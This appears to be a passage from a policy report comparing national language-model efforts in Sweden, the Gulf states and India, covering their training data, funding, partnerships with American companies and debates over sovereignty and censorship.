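Their test results only partly support the case. They measured how well each model predicts unseen text, on a scale where lower is better and 1 is perfect. The 40-billion-parameter GPT-SW3 scored 1.92 on Swedish. Falcon, a model of the same size from Abu Dhabi, scored 2.02 after training on only about 1 billion tokens of Swedish, perhaps a hundredth of what GPT-SW3 had. GPT-SW3's lead was much larger in Danish and Norwegian, but the Swedish result suggests that a good general model needs surprisingly little text in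 a language to come close to a model built for it.

GPT-SW3 averaged 49.7% on 13 English-language tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 51.6% for the largest GPT-3. That was respectable for a model with far fewer parameters and far less English training data. But OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 had been out for eight months by the time AI Sweden opened GPT-SW3 to everyone.

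### The field trials

Vinnova paid 6.1 million kronor, about $600,000, for a project that ran from September 2022 to September 2024 and tested whether organisations could use the model. Earlier work with Swedish public authorities had found demand for language models but too few skilled staff, poorly prepared data and no suitable hardware. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 validation project* proposed that AI Sweden and RISE run one shared model, which partners could reach through a web page or their own software. The aim was to "drastically reduce the threshold" for using advanced models.

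The partners came from the public sector, industry and universities. One was Region Halland, a regional health authority on the west coast, whose work on health care uses appears in AI Sweden's *Models & Resources*. Partners wanted the model to summarise and categorise documents, extract information and draft text. Commercial chatbots were becoming able to do these ordinary office tasks during the same two years.

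The trials fell short of those hopes. Vinnova's *GPT-SW3: a foundational model for Swedish NLP*, a closing summary written by the project's members, lists "limited performance compared to other models, legal obstacles, and technical constraints". Some partners also complained of poor coordination. The members had an incentive to make the project look good, so their admission that the model was weaker is credible. But the summary gives no scores and doesn't explain which legal or technical problems mattered most.

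GPT-SW3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including its own answer, which is perhaps three pages of Swedish. A long patient record or council report would have had to be split up before the model could summarise it.

The trials did give some support to the developers' argument for openness. Midway through, Ekgren and colleagues reported a clear need for models that organisations could modify and run on their own machines, even if these were slightly less capable than the leading ones. The need was probably real, but Swedish organisations could soon meet it by downloading weights from Meta or Mistral, without Sweden training its own model.

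### What replaced GPT-SW3, and what it left behind

In May 2024, before the trials had ended, AI Sweden (2024) announced a new strategy. It would train large models from scratch only in partnership with other European organisations, and would meet Swedish users' needs by adapting open models. One of its first releases was a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained further on the Nordic texts. Another, Tyr, combined a Swedish version of a Mistral model with an English legal model to answer basic legal questions.

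These releases are good evidence that the data stayed useful for longer than the model. AI Sweden used the collection it had built for GPT-SW3 to train both the new Llama and a smaller model for searching and classifying text. It also adapted GPT-SW3 to translate between Swedish and English. Researchers elsewhere still use the old models. In *SAGA* (2026), a study of training methods for Nordic languages, GPT-SW3's 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 87.3% on an automatic check of Danish grammar, against 76.8% for Phi-4, a multilingual model about ten times larger. Phi-4 is well behind the most capable models, though, and a grammar check doesn't measure whether text is accurate or useful.

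Magnus Sahlgren, AI Sweden's head of language research, said that GPT-SW3 had given his team the expertise to adapt models quickly. He was defending his own project, but the team's later work supports his claim. AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025) describes its part in OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputer centres that is building open models for all the EU's official languages. AI Sweden coordinates work on the models' vocabularies and post-training. Only adapting other people's models would have given the team little practice in designing a vocabulary.

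AI Sweden and Linköping University are also partners in TrustLLM, the Germanic-language project that Miðeind joined. Miðeind describes it as a three-year collaboration of 11 partners that began in November 2023 and aims for the best possible results in languages with little text. In a third project, AI Sweden and Germany's Fraunhofer institute set out to train models for 45 European languages and dialects on a supercomputer in Barcelona. Sweden doesn't have to pay for these models alone, but it has to share decisions about their data and design with its partners.

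The same expertise went into Svea, a digital assistant that AI Sweden is developing for public bodies. AI Sweden's language team helped produce training data for models that search municipal and government documents. AI Sweden says that a Swedish company hosts the assistant in Sweden. It also estimates that the assistant saves time worth 50 million kronor a year, but those savings can't be credited to GPT-SW3.

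According to a 2026 application for time on Berzelius, recorded in NSC's *SELLMA*, Swedes mainly use commercial systems from suppliers outside Europe. The GPT-SW3 project trained people and prepared data, but it didn't reduce this dependence on foreign systems. It is also unclear whether training from scratch was the cheapest way to gain the skills, because nobody knows what the same team would have learned by adapting Falcon or Llama once they became available.

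### The second Swedish model

The government returned to the idea in its AI strategy of February 2026. It wanted better access to Swedish language models for quality, cultural fit and digital sovereignty, according to the government's *Sweden's AI strategy in five minutes* (2026). It also promised a national coordinator to bring together the groups concerned with issues such as rights, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* (2026).

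On the same day, ministers and the Wallenberg foundation presented a new model project, now called SE.LLMA. The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson as saying that language models carry "history, culture, traditions, values". The money is mostly private, and the state's main contribution is public data. WASP's *New initiative aims to give Sweden its own large-scale AI language model* (2026) puts its funding at up to 30 million kronor, possibly rising to 40 million, plus time on Berzelius.

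SE.LLMA avoids two of GPT-SW3's weaknesses. Its researchers are adapting existing open European models, and the goal stated in the application for Berzelius time is "not to train a foundation model from scratch". The application proposes small models of about 8 billion parameters and larger ones of 70 to 120 billion. In a job advertisement, however, WASP promises models with hundreds of billions of parameters, built "from the ground up". The application is the better guide to the project's plans because it had to justify the computing time, and because a budget of 30 million kronor fits adaptation better than training from scratch.

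The second change is that authors, publishers and news companies are supplying the edited Swedish prose that GPT-SW3 lacked. They keep their copyright, and the project is working out licences that would pay them when others build commercial products on the models. WASP's *SE.LLMA* says that the texts will be used only for this project and not passed to others. This protects rightsholders more than Iceland's open licences do, but a later Swedish project will have to negotiate for the texts again.

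SE.LLMA could also answer a question that Iceland's experience left open, because its researchers plan to measure how much adding high-quality Swedish text improves small and large models. They plan to publish results as they go. The Wallenberg foundation hoped in February to finish most of the training during 2026, but the Berzelius allocation started only in late May and ran until 1 December. WASP's *WARA AI-TRICS*, an undated page written after the launch, still places the project in its "initial preparatory phase".

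The National Library has found another legal route to copyrighted texts. The government asked it to examine how public bodies could use its language models, and the library commissioned two outside legal opinions for its final report, *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller*. Both experts concluded that a research exception in Swedish copyright law allows the library to train models on its collections, and that research commissioned by other agencies can qualify. Because the texts often can't leave the library, it proposed that publicly funded Swedish models should have open weights wherever possible. Other agencies could then use models trained on the library's books and newspapers without receiving the texts.

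The library also pointed out that only a limited part of the national collections is digital. The Swedish government's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* includes extra money for the National Archives to digitise material for training AI. That investment is useful whether Sweden trains, adapts or buys models, because foreign labs are unlikely to have the text of newly scanned archives.

Sweden aims to depend less on foreign suppliers while still using them. In June 2025 its academic supercomputing organisation joined the National Library and the American chip company Nvidia to develop Swedish models. A specific aim was "sovereign AI capabilities" (NAISS, 2025). In its action plan, the government also promises a policy to strengthen public bodies' use of cloud services, taking security into account.

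In July 2026 the government gave the Swedish Tax Agency a role in the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. The agency already helps run a shared AI workshop for public bodies. One purpose of the new role was to strengthen independence, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker* (2026). In October the government authorised the agency to join the EU's joint purchasing agreement, as Regeringskansliet's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026) reports. The centres would give Swedish developers more computing power under European control, but would probably still run on American chips.

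## How the Gulf states build models and buy foreign ones

In November 2026 Inception42, an Abu Dhabi company, put its name to a new family of Arabic language models and agreed to spend five years helping OpenAI spread its models through the public sector, companies and education in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE uses both domestic and foreign models as a matter of policy, and with far more money than Sweden, where people use both largely because the domestic model wasn't good enough. Inception42 belongs to G42, a technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have their own models, and all three countries depend on American chips.

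### Falcon and Jais

Abu Dhabi's government backs both of the UAE's main model families, Falcon and Jais. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), part of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, develops Falcon, according to Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family*. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence develops Jais with G42's Inception and the American chip company Cerebras.

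*Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the paper on the first Jais model, groups Falcon with Meta's Llama as a model trained mostly on English. TII released the first Arabic Falcon model only in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*.

Jais was trained on Arabic from the start, but its developers ran short of Arabic text. They expanded their 55 billion tokens to 72 billion by machine-translating English books and Wikipedia, then to 116 billion by using the whole collection 1.6 times. They still trained on twice as much English. *Jais 2* (2026) describes two more models trained from scratch, the larger with 70 billion parameters. Their training data included more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion of other text.

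*Jais 3* (2026) describes the latest version, which comes in six sizes from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Each is adapted from a model in K2 Horizon, a fully open family that the same university trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3. Seventeen languages together made up about 7% of that text, and Arabic was the second-largest of them.

For both families, Emirati researchers now train a general model and then adapt it to Arabic. One reason is probably that the Arabic model inherits the general model's capabilities. Jais 2 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, while every Jais 3 model except the smallest inherits a limit of 512,000 from K2 Horizon. AI Sweden also switched to adapting existing models, but it had to start from ones that American and French companies had chosen to release.

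### How TII adapted Falcon to Arabic

TII's Falcon-H1-Arabic, released in January 2026, is one such adaptation, based on TII's own general model, Falcon-H1. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and so needs a lot of computation on long texts. Falcon-H1 is unusual in using a second mechanism alongside attention. This mechanism keeps a running summary of the text, and its computation grows only in proportion to length. The Arabic models have 3, 7 or 34 billion parameters, and the two larger ones can read 256,000 tokens at once.

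TII first collected and cleaned the text. It built filters for Arabic spelling and word structure and added much more material in dialect, because Egyptians, Moroccans and Gulf Arabs speak quite differently from the formal language of books and news. It then continued pre-training on around 300 billion tokens, which TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) describes as an almost equal mix of Arabic, English and multilingual text. The Arabic came to about 100 billion tokens if the mix had three equal parts, or about 150 billion if Arabic was half of it.

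Half or more of the Arabic model's training used English and other languages to preserve its coding, science and reasoning skills. A model that trains on one kind of text for a long time tends to lose other skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To guard against the same problem, the developers of Jais 3 drew a quarter of their training text from K2 Horizon's own earlier data.

In post-training, the last stage, TII trained the model on Arabic instructions, long documents and reasoning problems, and then on preferences between rival answers. TII says the 34-billion-parameter version scores higher than Llama models twice its size on a leaderboard of Arabic tests.

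These steps can change which kinds of Arabic a model writes, its knowledge of the region, how it follows instructions and which requests it refuses, but not its size or basic design. Developers can also add entries to the vocabulary, as an earlier Jais project did with Llama 2, but they then have to train the model to use them. TII does not describe doing this. Its release note equates 256,000 tokens with about 200,000 words, while its product page gives about 100,000, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to load a long Arabic contract.

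Developers who train a base model at home can fit its vocabulary to their own language. K2 Horizon's developers built its vocabulary from a collection of text that was roughly a quarter Arabic, so it needs an average of 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 4.17 for a vocabulary that OpenAI made for the GPT-4 generation. Iceland had to complain to OpenAI about the same weakness and wait for the next model.

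### How much of the Arabic is really Arabic

Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but makes up only about 0.5% of text on the web, against 46% for English, according to *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Qatar's model. The Jais 3 team therefore ran out of natural Arabic long before it had the 201.5 billion tokens it wanted. Web pages and literature supplied about 38 billion tokens, or 19%, and translated and synthetic sources supplied 44%.

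Much of the synthetic text came from Chinese models. GLM-5 translated English conversations into Arabic dialects, Jais 2 wrote a second version of each, and another model graded both. Alibaba's Qwen rewrote Arabic web pages in formal, humorous and simplified styles. The team also converted English text into 25 billion tokens of Arabizi, the Latin-letter Arabic that people use in text messages. Human checking was limited, and people rated only 50 short samples of the translated reasoning data.

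Such text can teach a model to write in a dialect, but the conversations are still about whatever English speakers were discussing. It may improve fluency more than cultural fit. Among other Gulf developers, TII says it trained Falcon-H1-Arabic on native Arabic without machine translation. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM used as much translated Arabic as natural Arabic, on the theory that translations help a model connect Arabic and English.

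Synthetic text also brings in traces of foreign models. While cleaning chat data that K2 Horizon had already trained on, the Jais 3 team removed 789,812 records in which the assistant named another model. An automated judge confirmed 27,120 cases in which the assistant claimed to be that other model, and 81% of these named ChatGPT. K2 Horizon, a base model trained in Abu Dhabi, had therefore apparently learned from text written by American models.

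The paper's best argument for local developers concerns filtering. Standard rules rejected 56% of a collection of hadith, the recorded sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, because they didn't recognise common words written with vowel marks. A list of swear words matched parts of innocent words such as *zabūn*, "customer". Fixing the list recovered 76% of the dialect documents it had removed. A foreign lab could easily throw away such texts without noticing, even if a government had donated them. But it could also copy the fixes, since the team published its recipes.

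### ALLaM and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed ALLaM by continuing the training of Meta's Llama 2 and by training another model from scratch, first on English. *ALLaM* (2024) reports a collection of 540 billion Arabic tokens, half of them translated. To choose the training mixture, the developers ran short trials with six ratios of Arabic to English. A mixture with 45% Arabic did best, judged on tests in both languages. This is consistent with TII's decision to keep so much non-Arabic text in its own training mixture.

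HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, now continues this work. At its launch it announced partnerships with Nvidia and AMD for chips and with Amazon for cloud services. That August it released a chat app built on ALLaM, and in November it agreed with Elon Musk's company xAI to build a large data centre in the kingdom. HUMAIN does in one company the work that the UAE divides among TII, its AI university and G42.

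AI in Arabia, a regional news site, slightly overstates the contrast between HUMAIN's models for businesses and TII's practice of sharing models freely. Developers can also download a small version of HUMAIN's ALLaM, and TII tested its own model against it. A Saudi ministry that wants independence from foreign companies could run ALLaM on its own machines, but HUMAIN's larger plans need a steady supply of American chips.

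### Fanar in Qatar

The Qatar Computing Research Institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University built Fanar. Abbas and colleagues treat sovereignty as an engineering requirement, and write that the institute designed, built and runs every component with "no dependency on external AI providers".

The main model, however, is an adaptation of Google's Gemma 3, which the institute trained on 256 Nvidia chips. Fanar still meets the permission test, since the institute already has the weights. The claim of no dependency is true of running the system, but much less so of how it was built. The first version of Fanar included a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, but the second version has no successor to that model. If Google stopped releasing open models, the institute would have to find another base or return to training small models.

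The Fanar team reports that Fanar 2.0 improved on every test it lists while using about 120 billion training tokens, against a trillion for the first version, and credits its preference for quality over quantity. That comparison is misleading because it leaves out the data Google used to train Gemma 3, the model Fanar 2.0 builds on. The new model also has 27 billion parameters, while the best of the old ones had 9 billion. The result is better evidence for the value of a strong starting point than for the value of choosing quality over quantity.

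Fanar's clearest advantage is the service built around its model. It sends each question about Islam to a specialised tool, such as one that calculates inheritance shares or finds a Quranic verse. It also marks quotations from the Quran in its answers and checks them afterwards, because misquoting scripture would quickly lose users' trust. Because the institute runs the service, it can train later versions on users' questions, which would otherwise go to a foreign lab.

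### Abu Dhabi's agreements with American companies

The UAE buys access to American AI and invests in the companies that make it. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. In February 2026 it co-led a funding round for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

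The largest project is Stargate UAE, a data centre complex that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the planned capacity as 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and says the UAE will also invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. A later report by Middle East AI News still gave 2026 as the date for the first stage.

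OpenAI began storing Emirati business customers' data inside the country in November 2025. In August 2026 it offered to run its models there as well, making the UAE the third market with that option. Public descriptions of Iceland's arrangement include no such terms. Abu Dhabi could offer capital, a site and energy, and Chatham House, a British research institute, regards cheap energy as a source of bargaining power for the Gulf states.

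On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi bodies signed four agreements with OpenAI. Under one, OpenAI's models check permit and certificate applications against government rules. WAM's *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) explains that the government first converts its regulations into a form software can read. Each assessment points to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first pilot already covers food imports.

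Reuters reported that the other agreements cover investment analysis for Mubadala, a state fund; the five-year partnership with Inception42; and the use of OpenAI's models across the operations of ADNOC, the state oil company. The government still uses domestic suppliers. According to Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026), it hired Inception in February to develop AI for procurement and personnel management, as part of a plan to run the first "AI-native government" by 2027.

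Running the models on chips in the UAE doesn't give Abu Dhabi the right to keep using them after a contract ends. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed American companies' sovereignty products and concluded that these products often change the form of dependence without removing it. The American government also has a say, since the chips need American export licences and OpenAI describes its programme for countries as building sovereign capability "in coordination with the U.S. government".

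The UAE has a better fallback than most buyers, because its institutes could run Jais 3 or Falcon if OpenAI withdrew. The machine-readable regulations should also work with another supplier's model. Moving a whole government to a weaker model would still be slow and unpleasant. G42 seems aware of the risk. In July 2026 it joined an alliance for open AI models started by Nvidia, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

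### The reported ChatGPT for the UAE

On 6 February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI and G42 were preparing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE (Albergotti 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). Unnamed people familiar with the project said the aim was to suit the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

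OpenAI officials confirmed part of this. They told Semafor that the version was for the UAE government to use, and that the company would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country, adjusted to local law, and would tell users when a legal restriction affected an answer. The article quotes nobody from G42, so its account of the political aim rests on unnamed people. Only one of them made the remark about the monarchy's line, which described what the Emirati side hoped for, not what OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI's published rules would forbid much of what that side hoped for, because they don't let localisation change the substance of the facts.

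According to Albergotti, OpenAI would adjust the finished model through post-training, because retraining it for each country would cost too much. Post-training can bring out a dialect already present in the pre-training data and change the model's tone and which topics it refuses to discuss, but it is a poor way to add large amounts of new knowledge. Users can also sometimes use prompts to get around restrictions added this way.

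WAM's account of the November agreements doesn't mention a special ChatGPT. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the government's partnership with OpenAI to early 2026. The Semafor report appeared at about the same time, so the project may have become the permit system, or it may still be under way. If it stays inside government, it will affect what civil servants read and draft but have much less effect on the public.

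Amrani (2026), commenting on the report in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, asked why the UAE didn't rely on its own models, even if they were less advanced. The most likely answer is that the difference in ability matters for government work. But Abu Dhabi's choice is weak evidence about the models' quality, because MGX owns OpenAI shares and the country has a data centre to fill.

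### Reasons for building, and the suspicion of censorship

The first reason the developers give is language. *Jais 2* says the model was "developed in the Arab world for the Arab world". In MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic*, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, spoke of new possibilities in education, healthcare, governance and business, "all in Arabic". General models remain weaker in the dialects, even though OpenAI's models already write good Arabic and Abu Dhabi's own ministries use them. The filtering mistakes the Jais team found also suggest that labs without Arabic specialists will keep missing things.

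Religion also matters in Qatar. Abbas and colleagues point out that Arabic is the liturgical language of over two billion Muslims and that global models rarely handle religious material well. The Jais 2 team trained its model on Islamic questions and on dream interpretation, a subject few American labs would consider. Someone has to decide which school of Islamic law a state's chatbot follows, and a lab in California is no better placed to do so than the state.

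The industrial motive explains why the same governments buy models as well as build them. Abu Dhabi wants to become a global centre for developing and using AI, and it needs customers, chips and skilled people more than it needs to build every model itself. A critic could object that this leaves the UAE dependent on the United States despite its spending. Emirati officials could answer that American labs now depend on the UAE too, because Emirati money and power stations support them.

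Influence is harder to document, since governments seldom announce it. The official launch statement for Stargate UAE, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), refers instead to "building a bridge" that spreads the benefits of AI. Models that anyone can download nonetheless give the UAE a presence in Arabic schools and companies far beyond its borders.

Critics suspect that cultural fit is partly a euphemism for control of speech. Albergotti's anonymous sources give them some support, as does the Qatari team's statement that owning the whole system allows "alignment with national values". Fanar's moderation filter was trained on 468,000 examples rated for harmlessness and cultural alignment, and the same technique can block an insult to religion or a complaint about the ruling family. Defenders reply that every lab trains its models to refuse some things, and that Gulf societies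 are entitled to set different limits than Americans do. This argument is persuasive on religion and manners but much less so on politics, because citizens of absolute monarchies have little say in what the limits are.

Open weights make some of this visible. Researchers can question Jais 3 or Falcon on forbidden subjects, compare them with the models they came from and retrain them to remove restrictions. Nobody outside OpenAI and its customer could do that with a private version of ChatGPT. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because open models now run on phones. In the UAE, these would include some of the state's own models.

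## How India funds several builders and debates payment for data

India's government pays private companies and universities to build language models, whereas Abu Dhabi builds them mainly through its own institutes. By July 2026, India had chosen 20 proposals to support. An Indian government committee has also proposed letting any AI company train on copyrighted works without asking, but the company would have to pay. This differs from both Iceland's free supply of data and Te Hiku's refusal.

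### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The cabinet approved the programme, called the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a budget of ₹104 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years. According to a budget table presented to parliament, 44% of this is for computing power, 19% for building models, 19% for financing startups and 2% for datasets.

Actual spending has been far lower. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, puts first-year spending at ₹0.19 billion. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for the second year, cut that to ₹8 billion, and then budgeted ₹10 billion for 2026–27. The agency that runs the Mission had received only ₹4 billion by 9 February 2026, 3.9% of the Mission's total budget, according to a parliamentary answer cited by the website veda.ng.

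The Mission mostly subsidises the use of chips that private cloud companies install. The companies quote a price, and the Mission approves the users and pays part of their bill. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's press office, reports more than 38,000 chips at ₹65 an hour (about 70 cents), nearly a third of the average price worldwide. The ₹65 price is probably an average after subsidy, because ministers told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that the average lowest bid was ₹115 before support of up to 40%, which would leave ₹69. Training a large model takes better chips than the average, such as Nvidia's H100, which PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists at ₹134 to ₹153 an hour before subsidy.

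Many of the chips seem to be idle. According to veda.ng, The Economic Times reported that users were running only 7,418 of the 33,099 chips that suppliers had committed. This may be why the suppliers were likely to offer capacity to global firms, as Business Standard reported in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

Most of the subsidy goes to builders of foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of approvals up to October 2026. These builders had received 83% of the ₹12.75 billion committed. Researchers, students and fellows had received 0.8%, and some researchers got a subsidy of ₹18.

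### How the Mission chose builders, and what the state gets back

The call for proposals opened on 30 January 2025 and drew 506 applications in three months, according to IndiaAI, the agency in charge. Officials assessed them monthly on a first-come, first-served basis, using criteria such as the team's record, its plan for finding Indian data and its finances. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the IT ministry, said applicants could build on an existing open model instead of training from scratch if their proposal convinced the experts, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

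The IndiaAI Mission chose its first builder, the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, in April 2025. It added three more startups in May, including Gnani AI, which was to build a voice model, and had 12 builders by February 2026. By July it had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, according to the IT minister's statement to Parliament, reported in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Spreading the money protects the government if one builder fails, but leaves less for each.

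In return, the government can use the models. Singh said builders could sell them but the state would "retain full autonomy" to use them for the public good. The government also planned to take shares in some builders after supporting them with grants or computing credits.

The startup Sarvam, for example, received 4,096 H100 chips for six months. This cost ₹2.47 billion, of which the Mission paid ₹0.99 billion (40%). In exchange, Sarvam issued debentures, a form of debt that converts into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported in June 2026 that the government expected to own 1–2% of the company. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15–30 million, compared with a subsidy of about $11 million.

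The terms for other builders are less clear. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites a person familiar with the scheme as saying that foundation models got a 100% subsidy on computing, whereas PIB describes support of up to 25%.

Sarvam also promised to release its subsidised models under permissive open-source licences, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. This promise is probably worth more to the state than the shares. The government can keep any weights it has downloaded even if Sarvam changes its plans or sells itself to a foreign buyer, which a 2% shareholder can't prevent.

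### Sarvam and BharatGen

The Mission asked Sarvam for an open model with 120 billion parameters to improve public services. Ten months later, around the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026, Sarvam released two open models, with 105 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both cover 22 Indian languages. Their mixture-of-experts design uses only some of the parameters for each token, so they cost less to run than their size suggests.

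IMPRI's review of the programme, *From Proposals to Products*, rates the larger model as competitive with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Sarvam's model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 98.6 on a set of mathematics problems, a much stronger result than Sweden achieved with GPT-SW3. Sarvam trained it from scratch in India for about $28 million in computing costs, though that figure may not cover everything it spent. But anyone could already download GPT-OSS-120B for free, so Sarvam had caught up with a model India didn't need to pay for. The scores are also weak evidence of how well Sarvam's model handles Indian languages, which OpenAI tests separately with its own set of questions, IndQA.

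BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, won the largest award, ₹9.9 billion or $112 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. Param2, the model it launched by February, has 17 billion parameters and also covers 22 languages. BharatGen plans to work up to a trillion-parameter "mother model". Most of the award can't have been paid out by February, because it was more than twice what the Mission's agency had received in total by then. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the university did less with ten times the money.

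Government use was still at an early stage. PIB described plans for UIDAI, the authority that runs India's Aadhaar digital identity system, to use Sarvam's technology for voice services and fraud alerts in 10 languages. The technology would run on UIDAI's own machines. Sarvam was also working with the states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu on computing centres. UIDAI is the best argument for a model the state can run itself, because few governments would want to send identity records to a foreign company. An adapted foreign open-weight model could also meet that requirement.

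On 17 November 2026 Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, warned in a speech that India risked becoming a "digital colony" by renting foreign AI. On the same day Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own models and foreign ones on chips in India, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Some of the foreign models were Chinese, and critics asked why a company with subsidised chips was building a business on them.

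Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan thought the question was legitimate but blamed government policy for backing a few companies instead of a whole industry. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, was more hopeful about India's position. Running Chinese weights on Indian machines at least fits Raghavan's worry about data, because users' questions stay in the country, but it fits less well with his wish for Indian models. It also suggests that some of Sarvam's customers want abilities its own models don't yet have.

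Sarvam now plans a trillion-parameter model for work such as coding and cybersecurity. On 26 November the government launched models from a new builder, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

### Should India train large models at all?

The best-known sceptic is Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT services company Infosys and helped design Aadhaar. At an event run by Meta in October 2024, he argued that India should build uses for AI rather than large language models, as Mathew reported in *‘Let the big boys in the Valley do it’*. That December Nilekani told reporters, "Foundation models are not the best use of your money." If India had $50 billion, he said, it should spend it on computing power, infrastructure and cloud services, according to Business Today (2024).

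Nilekani's main argument is that the money would be better spent on other things, since foreign companies were already spending huge sums on models that India could use to improve farming, health care and education. He repeated the argument in August 2026, adding that India's digital public services and many small businesses would help it spread AI quickly, according to Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026).

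The builders replied that Nilekani had overestimated the cost. Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, a response to him, argued that a useful model required innovation rather than "endless resources". Raghavan added in 2026 that most AI is "English first" and that about 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Manish Gupta, the head of Google Research India, also disagreed with Nilekani, even though Indian models could compete with Google's. Telecomlive's *Google counters Nilekani; says it’s not LLM vs use cases* reported his view that India shouldn't give up on foundation models.

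Sarvam's model cost $28 million, a tiny fraction of the $50 billion Nilekani had in mind, which supports the builders' case on cost. But the model only matched a free one, and Nilekani's argument was about competing with the best. The Takshashila Institution notes that the Mission's models are meant to be interfaces between citizens and public services, and that the most advanced reasoning remains in American and Chinese models. Adapting an open-weight model would probably be enough for such an interface. The better reasons for training from scratch are that it builds skills and protects India if foreign developers stop releasing good models.

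The builders got most of the Mission's computing subsidy as well as its funding for models. This makes the budget less of a compromise between the two sides than it looks from the allocations, which give computing more than twice as much as models.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, criticised both uses of the money. He argued that public money should go to language data because chips get cheaper every year without India's help, but language data does not. The idle chips support his argument. His weakest assumption is that India will always be able to buy chips on the open market, since access depends on foreign suppliers and, for some countries, on American export licences.

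### AIKosh, Bhashini and the data that foreign companies collect

AIKosh is the Mission's public platform for datasets and models. It grew from 367 datasets in May 2025 to 7,541 in February 2026, but these cover 20 sectors, so the total is a poor measure of how much text or speech India has in each language. By December 2025, about 11,000 registered users had made 26,000 downloads, or a little over two each.

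PIB describes AIKosh as a shared national resource and mentions no rule against foreign companies using it. Since 2017, a separate licence has let developers reuse non-sensitive government data published on another site. A foreign lab could presumably train on that material, as it could on Iceland's collections. India restricts its subsidised chips more tightly, since the Mission must approve each user.

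Bhashini, launched in July 2022, mainly provides translation and speech tools in more than 36 languages, so that people can use public services without reading or writing English. It has over 350 models and 450 active customers. It also gathers data through Bhasha Daan, a website where people can donate speech and translations.

Foreign companies also collect Indian data. Google works with the Indian Institute of Science on Project Vaani, which records speech from districts across the country and publishes it for anyone to use. This benefits Google's competitors, including Sarvam, as well as Google.

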